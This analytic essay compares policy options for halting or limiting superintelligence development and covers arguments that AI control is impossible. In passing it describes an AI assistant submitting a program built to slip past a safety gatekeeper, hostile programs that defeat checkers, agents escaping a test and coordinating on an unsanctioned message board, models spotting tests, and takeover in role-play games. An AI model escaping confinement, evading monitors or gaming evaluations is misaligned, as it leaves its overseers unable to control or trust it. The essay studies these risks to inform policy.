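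Another supporter disputes the research advantage, arguing that the things current AI systems do well, or soon will, are not what holds alignment research back. On this view, stronger models would add considerable danger but little progress, and dozens of companies would have to apply the best safety methods correctly every time. A deal that allowed development past the obvious stopping point might also be weaker, since "no new frontier models" is easier to defend than a limit set at some higher level of expertise.

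I find no experiment that could settle how much faster research would go under Plan A.

The closest thing to evidence is a set of role-playing exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred of these, and about ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says those ten or so went much better on average. But the players in them started with agreement in principle, which is the hardest thing to get, and the games did not compare Plan A with Plan S.

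### How futility changes the ranking

If the research cannot succeed, stronger models do not help it, but working with them is still dangerous. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose that either deal collapses after ten years and somebody then builds superintelligence. As in the earlier model, the chance of catastrophe is 90% without a solution and 10% with one. Suppose also that Plan A gives the research a 60% chance of success and Plan S a 30% chance, if success is possible at all. Finally, let the chance of a catastrophe while the deal is still in force be 5% under Plan A, because its models are closer to the dangerous level, and 1% under Plan S. The overall chances of catastrophe are then:

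| | Research can succeed | Research is futile |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 45% | 90.5% |
| Plan S | 66% | 90.1% |

Plan S comes out only slightly ahead in the second column, because both plans end in the same disaster. Someone unsure which column applies should prefer Plan A unless they are about 98% certain that the research cannot succeed. Even strong doubts about the research are therefore a poor reason to choose Plan S if the deal will collapse in ten years anyway.

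The difference grows if the halt might last. The same dangers, spread evenly, come to about 0.5% a year for Plan A and 0.1% for Plan S. If each plan also has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, the chance of getting through fifty years without a breakdown or a catastrophe is about 47% under Plan A and 58% under Plan S.

One possible answer is Lifland's guess that better AI would help to stabilise a deal, for instance by providing new technology to support it. If it halved Plan A's breakdown risk to 0.5% a year, the plan's chance of lasting fifty years would rise to about 61%, putting it ahead again. But Lifland is not confident of this, since rapid progress could also be destabilising. If the research is futile, the choice between the plans therefore depends largely on which makes a halt last longer.

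Plan A's value also depends on why the research would fail. If human researchers are too slow, Plan A may solve the problem, and Kokotajlo himself doubts that they could finish in ten years without help. If nobody can check whether a model is aligned, Plan A looks much worse, because its governments have to make that judgement every time they raise the capability ceiling. If people can manage expert-level AI but can never align a superintelligence, the best policy might be Plan A without its last step, which would keep AI permanently just below the forbidden level while preserving most of the economic benefits.

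### Can a ten-year deal become an indefinite one?

When an interviewer suggested to Kokotajlo that people might still lack confidence in alignment at the end of the ten-year pause, he called that entirely reasonable and said that "we can just keep extending things". The plan does not force anyone to build superintelligence. In the scenario, governments choose to proceed because researchers have solved the relevant problems, and they could have kept delaying otherwise.

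Asked whether researchers would succeed with enough time, Kokotajlo said that they probably would if the world carried out Plan A really well, but that, all things considered, "we are not going to solve these problems in time". His pessimism is mostly about politics. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he and his co-authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo also thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. He therefore expects something like the second sense of futility, in which a solution exists but arrives too late.

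A deal like Plan A has some of what a longer halt would need. Inspectors would already be in the data centres, and officials on both sides would have worked together for years. If the ceiling rises only when both governments agree, either can keep it where it is by refusing. Negotiators would do well to write this into the deal at the start, because a deal that expires unless both sides renew it would end the halt if they failed to agree.

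But the deal is meant to last about ten years, for reasons that would get stronger with time. Alexander lists the familiar ways a halt can break down, along with other threats, such as nuclear war, that would continue during it. He concludes that the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. If the research is futile, the deal has no such purpose, and all these problems would remain after thirty years.

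Alexander would even wait until 2100 if it took that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe. But by then, governments would have given fully aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other threats to the deal, and he relies on those systems to make the long wait safe. If nobody can align even expert-level AI, those systems will not exist, and people will have to maintain the halt themselves.

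They would also be keeping it going from a dangerous position. After ten years of Plan A, the world would have expert-level AI, far more computing power and a large published literature on how to train advanced models. If the deal broke down, the switches in the data centres could remove much of the new computing power, but researchers would still know what they had read. A country that left the deal would need much less work to build more advanced AI than if development had stopped at the start.

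Political patience might run out first. In one of the exercises that began with a deal, the players only restricted computing power and made little progress on alignment for several years. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, AI advanced quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. So few games prove little about real governments, but they show how a halt could end because it had produced no results, as would happen if the research were futile.

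Governments that took seriously the possibility that alignment research is futile could make the fallback safer by building less computing power. One participant in the discussion of Plan A suggested restricting the supply of computing power heavily while allowing algorithms to improve, and thought that in many cases this alone would delay dangerous AI by 15–30 years. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to limits of this kind. If such a deal broke down, countries would need time to build the missing data centres before they could race at full speed. But the limits would also make it harder to use safer designs that are less efficient. A design that needs ten times as much computing power is easy to accommodate when the supply grows tenfold every year or two, but a serious burden when the supply is not growing at all. The precautions that would help most if alignment research is futile would therefore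 slow down research that could succeed.

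## The case for never building superintelligence: control is impossible

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long alignment research needs, but both expect it to be worth waiting for. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, thinks no amount of time would be enough. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he had worked on AI safety for almost a decade before he realised this. He made the argument in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and published a journal version in 2022.

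### Four kinds of control

In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He wants to be certain of both safety and control. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover easier cases.

He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

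- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: the car works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car waits for no order and drives to the gym, because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds of control provides both complete safety and complete control. He challenges explicit control with a paradox in which an AI ordered to disobey disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Under delegated control the machine decides everything, so people control nothing. The other two kinds give up some safety for some control, or the reverse.

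The paradox proves very little. A perfectly loyal human servant could not obey that order either, and no harm would come of it. The argument about delegated control is more serious, but it concerns the loss of control, not the disaster that might follow. Yampolskiy compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who are well cared for by their parents but not in charge. He grants that losing control need not mean extinction. A superintelligence that acted as a trustworthy guardian might even count as aligned. Anyone who calls alignment research futile therefore also has to show that people cannot build such a guardian.

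### A perpetual safety machine

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a popular article Yampolskiy wrote with a co-author, argues that to control a superintelligence, people must explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. It argues that people can do none of these fully. His proof about prediction is that a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

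Safety doesn't require anyone to predict every decision, though. Yampolskiy himself says in *Roman Yampolskiy*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, that he can predict that a chess program will beat him but not which moves it will make. Similarly, someone might know that an AI will not kill anybody without knowing what it will do. But people know a chess program's aim and have watched it win many times. They would have no such record for a superintelligence, and giving it a known aim is the problem alignment research is meant to solve.

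Yampolskiy likes to compare permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, sets out his reasoning. AI systems will keep improving, start to modify themselves and be exposed to people who want to misuse them, and a fatal mistake leaves no second chance. Permanent safety therefore means writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more, which nobody has done with complex software. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where guarantees about the original code would not cover them.

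On Into the Impossible he gives this some numbers. Suppose one decision in a billion is fatal, and the system makes a billion decisions a minute. The chance of surviving the first minute is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 37%,

and the chance of surviving ten minutes is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of lasting a century at that pace, the error rate would have to be about two in a billion billion.

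But this argument treats every decision as an independent risk, and the decisions of one system may have a common cause. Suppose its developers are 90% sure that their design will never choose to kill anyone. If they are right, it will never do so, however many decisions it makes, so the chance of survival stays at 90%. Yampolskiy can reply that the design will change, because the system learns and rewrites itself.

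Much then depends on whether an AI can keep its goals while it changes. But some risk at every step need not add up to certain disaster. If the first change carried a 1% risk of losing the goals, and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would always stay below 2%. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying, roughly, that an impossibility proof would have to show that nobody can know this total is low. Yampolskiy's own proofs show only that nobody can be 100% certain, which is a weaker claim.

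He also surveys impossibility results from other fields, such as Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Yampolskiy said on Into the Impossible that there are more than fifty such results and that refuting one would not affect his conclusion. But even fifty proofs that something cannot be perfect do not rule out a version that is good enough, and countries still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem.

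Finally, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who say that control is achievable. He says that nobody has proved it is, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend much money on it. This is a sensible rule for deciding who may build superintelligence, because a company that wants to build something that might kill everyone should first show that it won't. But the lack of a proof doesn't settle whether a safe design exists, and Yampolskiy asserts that none does. He needs that stronger claim to justify a permanent ban, since a missing proof can only justify a halt until somebody provides one.

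### Why no program can check every program

The most precise argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled comes from the theory of computation. It begins with the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The problem is to determine, given a program and its input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that always answers this question correctly, for any program and any input.
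2. Use it to write a contrary program. This reads the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if its input were its own text. If the checker answers "it stops", the contrary program runs for ever. If the checker answers "it runs for ever", the contrary program stops.
3. Now give the contrary program its own text. Whatever the checker answers, the contrary program does the opposite, so the checker is wrong. No such checker can exist.
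4. Next, suppose somebody has a safety checker that can always tell whether a program will ever do some forbidden thing. Take any program P and write a new one: "Run P in isolation, and if it stops, do the forbidden thing."
5. The new program does the forbidden thing if P stops, and otherwise never does. The safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem for any P. Since nothing can do that, no perfect safety checker exists.

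Rice's theorem extends this to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Yampolskiy applies the theorem to safety and reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can write a general test for whether a program will harm humans.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. One rule is that a program must never open a particular safe. The assistant submits a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looks for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program obeys this rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The safe stays shut in tests of up to a million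 steps, but it might still open later.

The gatekeeper can catch any program that opens the safe if it watches for long enough, but no amount of watching will clear every program that never opens it. Other rules are even harder to check by watching. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. Watching can't show that the program has broken this rule, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow. It also can't show that the program will always follow the rule, because an answer today doesn't guarantee that the next customer will get one.

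A time limit helps only in theory. If the rule covers just a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for a million steps and see whether it breaks the rule. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must use almost the whole time limit on some programs, which is hardly practical for a system that will run for decades.

### One safe design would be enough

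The theorem covers all programs, but engineers need only one program that they can verify. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully check a noughts and crosses program from its source code. A checker can also avoid mistakes if it is allowed to return "don't know". If people run only the programs it certifies as safe, no dangerous program will run, though some harmless ones will be blocked too.

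Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper cannot sort every program correctly, but can use a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Pérez-Acle explicitly denies that the theorems make gatekeeping hopeless or show that current AI agents will fail.

Yampolskiy answers this objection in his 2022 paper with an estimate based on conference attendance. A leading machine learning conference might attract 10,000 people, and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. Otherwise, people who had thought little about safety would build it, so it might as well be an arbitrary program.

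This argument is about who will get there first, and a government could change the odds by letting nobody else try. It is a good reason for regulation, or for a slowdown that lets safety researchers catch up, but it does not show that they would fail. By June 2026 Yampolskiy had stopped relying on the halting problem. He told Into the Impossible that developers could get round it by designing programs that stop. He worries instead that a system that learns and improves itself will behave in ways nobody thought to test.

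That worry remains despite the objection, because developers cannot read most of what training produces and so do not choose a model's design the way an engineer chooses a bridge's. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who puts the chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space at roughly zero, but hopes for better odds because people will design the real one. A trained model falls somewhere between an alien machine and one that people designed. This is a reason to doubt present methods, though other methods might produce a system that people can verify.

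Defining safety is also a problem. "Never open the safe" is an exact rule, but nobody has an equally exact version of "never harm humanity". A proof that the AI follows a rule gives little assurance of safety if the rule is wrong.

Finally, a superintelligence might deliberately write programs to deceive the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with others designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and found that the theoretical obstacle arises much more from hostile programs than from typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software but not about a misaligned superintelligence. The gatekeeper could still refuse everything it could not certify, but that might include most of what people wanted a superintelligence for.

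*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and claims impossibility results from five fields, including a proof that real-world safety rules contain more information than any feasible neural network could store. Even so, it proposes limiting AI to a level of capability at which people can still verify its safety, and research might raise that level by improving verification.

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 against giving up too early, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and a single working design would refute it. People could have called aeroplanes or nuclear power impossible too, he argued. He also pointed out that human beings are minds, and some of them are nice. He thought that anyone should study such a problem in the best available detail before declaring it impossible, especially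 with so much at stake.

Yudkowsky observed that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof or can just mean "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever meant the second. Yampolskiy says he means the first. This seems right for perfect control, but his case against good-enough control is still mostly that he can't see any way to achieve it. Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic since 2008, although he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute still think alignment is possible but far off.

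The existence of nice humans is weaker evidence that superintelligence can be made safe than it seems. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification podcast that nobody has ever managed to make a safe human, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. Society copes because people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain an individual. A group could not restrain something vastly more intelligent than all its members.

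### When is "good enough" good enough?

Tam Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote the Scientific American article in which Jan Leike defended "good enough" solutions. Hunt accepts Yampolskiy's view that people can only ever make AI probably safe, and thinks this is not enough because a superintelligence would find and exploit the smallest gap. Leike told Hunt that where to set the bar depends on how the technology develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if AI began to improve explosively before anyone had a strong solution. "You already know the answer to this question", Leike replied. His position therefore depends on a good-enough solution arriving in time.

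Yampolskiy was more hopeful than Hunt. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

Yampolskiy and Hunt both describe the problem as unsolvable, but the joke hides a large disagreement between them. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% without a solution and 10% with one, as in the earlier model, Yampolskiy's figures imply that the research would save about 65 million lives on average. Hunt's imply that it would save less than a hundredth of one life, which makes it practically worthless.

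Hunt calls for a global pause in frontier development "while we hold a collective debate on AI safety", rather than a permanent ban. Hunt believes that the search for safer AI encourages companies to carry on in the hope that someone will find a solution in time. The pause is therefore meant to give the public time to decide what to do, and it would be useful even if researchers learned nothing. But Hunt does not say what should happen if the debate ends without agreement, although the debate has to end in a ban if no solution is ever coming.

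### How could anyone know?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios, including one in which safety research cannot succeed. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, safety is achievable but needs a great deal of work. In pessimistic ones, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and very advanced AI must not be developed or deployed. Anthropic's task would then be to collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the company might instead support a halt while the research continued.

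This partly answers Zvi's complaint that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. Anthropic names the failure of its safety techniques as a key indicator, and wants better ways of measuring safety to convince others. But it does not say how many techniques would have to fail, or for how long.

It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. The techniques would then appear to work, and the main indicator of a pessimistic scenario would be absent when people most needed it. Anthropic therefore assumes that a pessimistic scenario is possible until there is sufficient evidence against it. This rule is cautious, but it needs a standard of evidence that a model that only appears safe could not meet.

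Looking for the evidence may be dangerous too. Anthropic expects that only work with large models can produce compelling evidence that large models are very dangerous. If so, researchers who want to prove that nobody should build superintelligence may have to build systems closer and closer to it. Yampolskiy objects on The Great Simplification that a system might be able to escape during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. A company that found such proof would also have to announce that its main product had no future, which is a good reason to give outsiders access to the evidence.

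Evidence from 2026 has not settled whether superintelligence can be controlled. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, confirmed a prediction he published in 2012, that AI would escape any confinement. He was alarmed that nobody had noticed for months. He spoke of thousands of agents, but the notes to the episode, *Don't Build Gods*, refer to seven hundred that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Amodei took the same incident as a reason to give researchers more time.

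Both readings are reasonable. Suppose a pessimist would have put the chance of such an incident by now at 95%, and an optimist who knew how fast the companies were racing would have put it at 80%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist only a 54% chance of being right.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Pessimists can conclude that tests will become useless as models improve. Optimists can reply that researchers noticed the problem and can try to design tests that models do not recognise. Optimists will also be encouraged that random programs rarely cause trouble in Pérez-Acle's simulations, while pessimists will say that a superintelligence is nothing like a random program. Findings about today's systems can hardly refute either side, because optimists are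 making a claim about what researchers could do with more time, and pessimists about machines that do not exist yet.

Yampolskiy does predict that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail in some way. Like the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer, this prediction has no deadline. A mechanism that has worked for fifty years may still fail next year, and Yampolskiy has advised anyone whose security system has not failed to "just wait longer". If a mechanism does fail, someone can propose another. Observation alone could therefore never prove him right or wrong.

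A more useful test would apply the same safety methods to several generations of models. One team could hide a dangerous flaw in each new model, and another could try to find and remove it without knowing what it was. The pessimists would have real evidence if the second team did steadily worse as models improved, despite more money and better tools, and a weaker case if it kept succeeding. Researchers would still have to extrapolate the result to superintelligence, but both sides would have made predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

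A proof about the kinds of AI that people build would be better still. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out within ten years to be either solvable or provably impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of which. Christiano adds that discovering alignment is impossible would itself be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and countries would find it easier to agree not to build one.

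### A ban that no discovery could lift

Yampolskiy's policy proposals have become stricter. In 2022 he wanted governments to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and called for more safety research because it could make AI safer, even if never completely safe. In June 2026, on the podcast Into the Impossible, he described a moratorium that would last until somebody solved the control problem. He said it would become a permanent ban if he was right that control is impossible, and that he would be glad to be wrong. By September he was saying on The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and that the ban had to be permanent.

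On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause in developing advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

If control is impossible and nobody makes a mistake, the June and September versions of Yampolskiy's proposal have the same effect. But officials might accept a false solution, and companies would have a strong incentive to offer one. If officials had a 0.5% chance of accepting one each year, the moratorium would have about a 39% chance of ending by mistake within a century. A permanent ban largely removes this danger, but if Yampolskiy is wrong and someone finds a real solution, the law will forbid its use.

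A permanent ban is therefore best for someone who is almost certain that control is impossible, or who has very little faith in the officials who would judge a solution. Yampolskiy often says that superintelligence has a 99% chance of causing extinction. He told The Great Simplification that he uses the figure to express the impossibility of control, not as a precise forecast, just as anyone would give a perpetual motion machine no chance of working. But in June he also acknowledged that researchers might discover something the following year. If he meant that, the conditional moratorium suits his views better.

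Yampolskiy would still allow a great deal of AI, such as a system that only folds proteins, which scientists could use to cure diseases. He wants to stop the training of general systems on all available data to make them as capable as possible. The ban would therefore begin well below superintelligence, and someone would have to decide where. His own paper shows why this is hard. He recommends building collections of narrow systems, which are easier to control one at a time, but observes that together they may act as an AGI. A law that permitted every narrow system would need to define when a collection had become too general.

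A permanent ban, like control of a superintelligence, would have to work forever, since one successful violation could be fatal. Yampolskiy can fairly reply that people are easier to restrain than something much more intelligent than people. But governments could not tell the public, as they can under a conditional moratorium, that the sacrifice will end when the research succeeds. They would have to persuade each new generation to give up superintelligence for good, including people who had never seen the danger and might be dying of diseases they believed it could cure.

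## The case for a halt of unknown length: the research needs decades or another route

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop frontier development as firmly as Yampolskiy does, but they write that alignment "does not look to us like it is fundamentally unsolvable" (*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They think today's researchers are nowhere near solving it with today's methods. They and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore want a halt that lasts until something important changes, which could take decades.

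### Thirty years and one attempt

Yudkowsky made the main argument in TIME in March 2023, in response to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, even if "safe" only meant that it did not kill everyone.

This comparison is rough because the time it took to build AI doesn't determine how long aligning it will take. For much of those 60 years the field was small and its computers were slow, so a large, well-funded alignment effort might go faster, though it might go slower if researchers cannot safely test their ideas. The comparison is a reason to expect a long wait, but not to plan for 30 years in particular.

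Yudkowsky's other argument is that nobody gets a second attempt. Suppose each new design has a 30% chance of working. Engineers who can build ten designs in turn, each with an independent chance, will almost certainly find one that works:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

If the first failure kills everyone, the chance of success stays at 30%. To raise it to 97%, researchers would have to make the first design that reliable before anyone switched it on. They would need to understand it far better than engineers usually understand a first attempt, which takes time even if the problem is not unusually hard.

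Amodei would reply that researchers can learn from failures in weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons will still apply to a machine that could kill everyone, and neither side can test whether they will without building such a machine.

Yudkowsky concluded that the moratorium had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. He considered an exception for AI that works only on biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters. He objected to the letter calling for a six-month pause because he saw no plan for survival that needed only six months, and wrote that he would have backed the pause if there had been one.

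MIRI's history, which its chief executive Malo Bourgon recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, helps to explain this pessimism. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It began a new research push in 2017, which Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed". In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

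These pessimists have at least tried to solve the problem. But one institute's failure is weak evidence about approaches it did not try, and the large trained models that most alignment researchers now study did not exist for most of that time.

### Why not a short pause?

In the draft treaty they wrote for MIRI in November 2025, Scher and colleagues explain why they want a long halt. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. But experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and five years might not be enough. A treaty that allows for decades still lets governments end the halt early if the research goes well. If they sign a five-year treaty and the research goes badly, they have to negotiate a new one just as the old one runs out.

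The authors also consider a shortcut, in which a brief pause is enough because AI systems do the alignment research. Anthropic has worked on this, as did a team at OpenAI that has since disbanded, and Plan A relies on it too. Scher and colleagues see two problems:

- The first AI systems as capable as human researchers may not be able to solve alignment quickly. Stronger ones would have a better chance, but building them is more dangerous.
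- The systems may not be aligned themselves. People would then have to get useful work out of machines that did not share their aims, and would struggle to know whether they had succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody could check the results. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but no similar procedure exists for a claim that a new AI design will never turn against people. Developers therefore can't train an AI to make such claims correctly, or tell whether the claims it makes are correct.

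This seems to be a good argument against relying on AI for the final answer. It is weaker against using AI for the many smaller tasks whose results people can check, such as finding a flaw that a colleague has deliberately hidden in a model. Scher and colleagues say nobody should be very confident in the shortcut and call it an irresponsible gamble with so much at stake, though they do not claim that it must fail.

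### Smarter researchers

If today's researchers cannot solve the problem and AI cannot be trusted to solve it, someone else has to. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people much more intelligent than anyone now alive will do so.

They mean more than faster researchers. They are worried by how sure the alchemists were that they were making progress. Scientists become attached to their theories and usually give them up only after repeated failures, which is tolerable when the damage from a failure is limited to one laboratory. If alignment researchers have the same weakness, more time may make their theories more convincing without making those theories correct.

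Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice such mistakes in their own reasoning. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they describe researchers so clever that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it really would. Examiners could test for this ability by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened. Accurate forecasts about engineering projects would be better evidence of good judgement about superintelligence than a reputation, though they would not prove it.

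A further page on the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, lists research on possible methods, including selecting embryos over several generations, editing the genes of embryos or adults, and connecting brains to computers. MIRI's leaders have also proposed whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software.

Benson-Tilsen, whose research appears in that list, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk of extinction. Making them less intelligent would presumably not reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one. The weak point is that intelligence helps people who build dangerous AI as well as people who try to make it safe. A halt would improve the argument because most of the first group would have to stop, but a secret project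 could also recruit brilliant people.

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that a child enhanced today would need 20–25 years to become an active researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the research itself to then take a large number of such people years or decades. If the biotechnology takes ten years, growing up takes 25 and the research takes 15, the halt must last 50 years. If methods that work on adults are ready in the same ten years, it must last 25.

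| Yearly risk that the halt breaks down | Chance of lasting 25 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 61% |
| 5% | 28% | 8% |

A method for adults would therefore be very valuable, especially if the halt is fragile. Enhancement might also make the halt less fragile. The book's website suggests that smarter people could design better treaties and institutions, and that faster progress in medicine and science would weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence. In the earlier formula, u ÷ (u + h), enhancement would then raise u, the yearly chance of a way out, and lower h, the yearly risk of breakdown. If both start at 1%, the way out has a 50% chance of coming first. If u rises to 1.5% and h falls to 0.5%, that chance rises to 75%.

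All this assumes that the enhanced people would be on everyone else's side. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest share most of other people's basic motives. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) disputes this for plans that would create something like a successor species, with IQs of perhaps 300 or more. A commenter on Bourgon's post has a similar worry about brain emulations, which could run so fast that they would experience what felt like millions of years. The commenter fears that even the nicest person might destroy everyone else by accident, given that much time and power.

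Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest proposal, which is to enhance people slowly, starting with those who are visibly kind, and have them work in well-designed institutions. The enhanced researchers would need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, but they would not need to be superintelligent themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such a group might try to seize power.

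Enhancing humans poses a problem similar to the one Scher and colleagues see in using AIs as researchers, since a more capable helper is both more useful and more dangerous. The problem is surely milder with humans. A modestly enhanced person still needs sleep, cannot make a thousand copies of themselves, and has a mind that other people can partly understand. But nobody knows whether any level of enhancement would be enough to solve alignment while still being safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain that the plan would work, and recommend investing in several routes that do not depend on AI.

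### AI that people build instead of grow

Another route, which Yudkowsky and Soares favor, is to build a different kind of AI out of parts people understand. Developers now grow their models through training and mostly cannot read what it produces. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that surviving superintelligence would probably mean not making it out of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers".

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one proposal of this kind, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would train a neural network in the usual way, work out which algorithm it had learned, and rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code. They would attach a formal proof that the code met a set of safety requirements, and computers would refuse to run code without a valid proof. This avoids the problem that no checker can judge every program, which is a proven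 theorem, but somebody would still have to define "safe" exactly. Finke also notes that many AI developers treat provably safe systems as out of reach.

Research of this kind might also undermine the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would learn enough about today's models to build much more efficient ones long before they understood the models fully, and before they knew enough to align them. A forbidden system might then need far fewer chips, so the risk of the halt breaking down would rise before the research offered a way out of it, if it ever did.

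MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts not only computing power but also research into methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, an international technical body could still approve special training runs, such as those for narrow safety purposes. The body's officials would have to judge which discoveries would help people understand AI without helping them build it. They might often refuse projects that would have led to a solution.

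Enhancement has an advantage here because its tools do not make superintelligence easier to build. The people it produced might, but only a generation later.

### Why this is not a permanent ban

MIRI's leaders say they want superintelligence eventually. Bourgon writes that they would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it, and on the podcast Clearer Thinking he described the abundance it could bring if people could steer it. Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*. They think humanity may get all of the benefits if it waits but will get none if it rushes.

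They also doubt that a permanent ban is possible. Researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or someone would evade the rules. Keeping humanity at its present level for ever might require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would think it a poor choice even without such control.

So they are still arguing for buying time, but to find a better way to do the research. In the earlier model of a pause, the chance of a solution, S, can still rise, whereas a permanent ban rests on the assumption that it never can.

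The difference affects what governments should do during the halt. A permanent ban requires inspectors and public support. A halt based on MIRI's diagnosis also requires laboratories working on gene editing or new kinds of AI, because otherwise S will stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people who disagree about enhancement can still agree to shut down frontier development first. That may be enough to start a halt, but not to end one if the signatories never agreed on what to do with the time.

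### When could the halt end?

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate, but suggest four:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record over several years of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI;
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

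Governments might add others, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. The May 2026 summary is less specific. It refers to "breathing room" for urgent research into "the safe design of superhuman minds", and for stronger international coordination and more resilient infrastructure.

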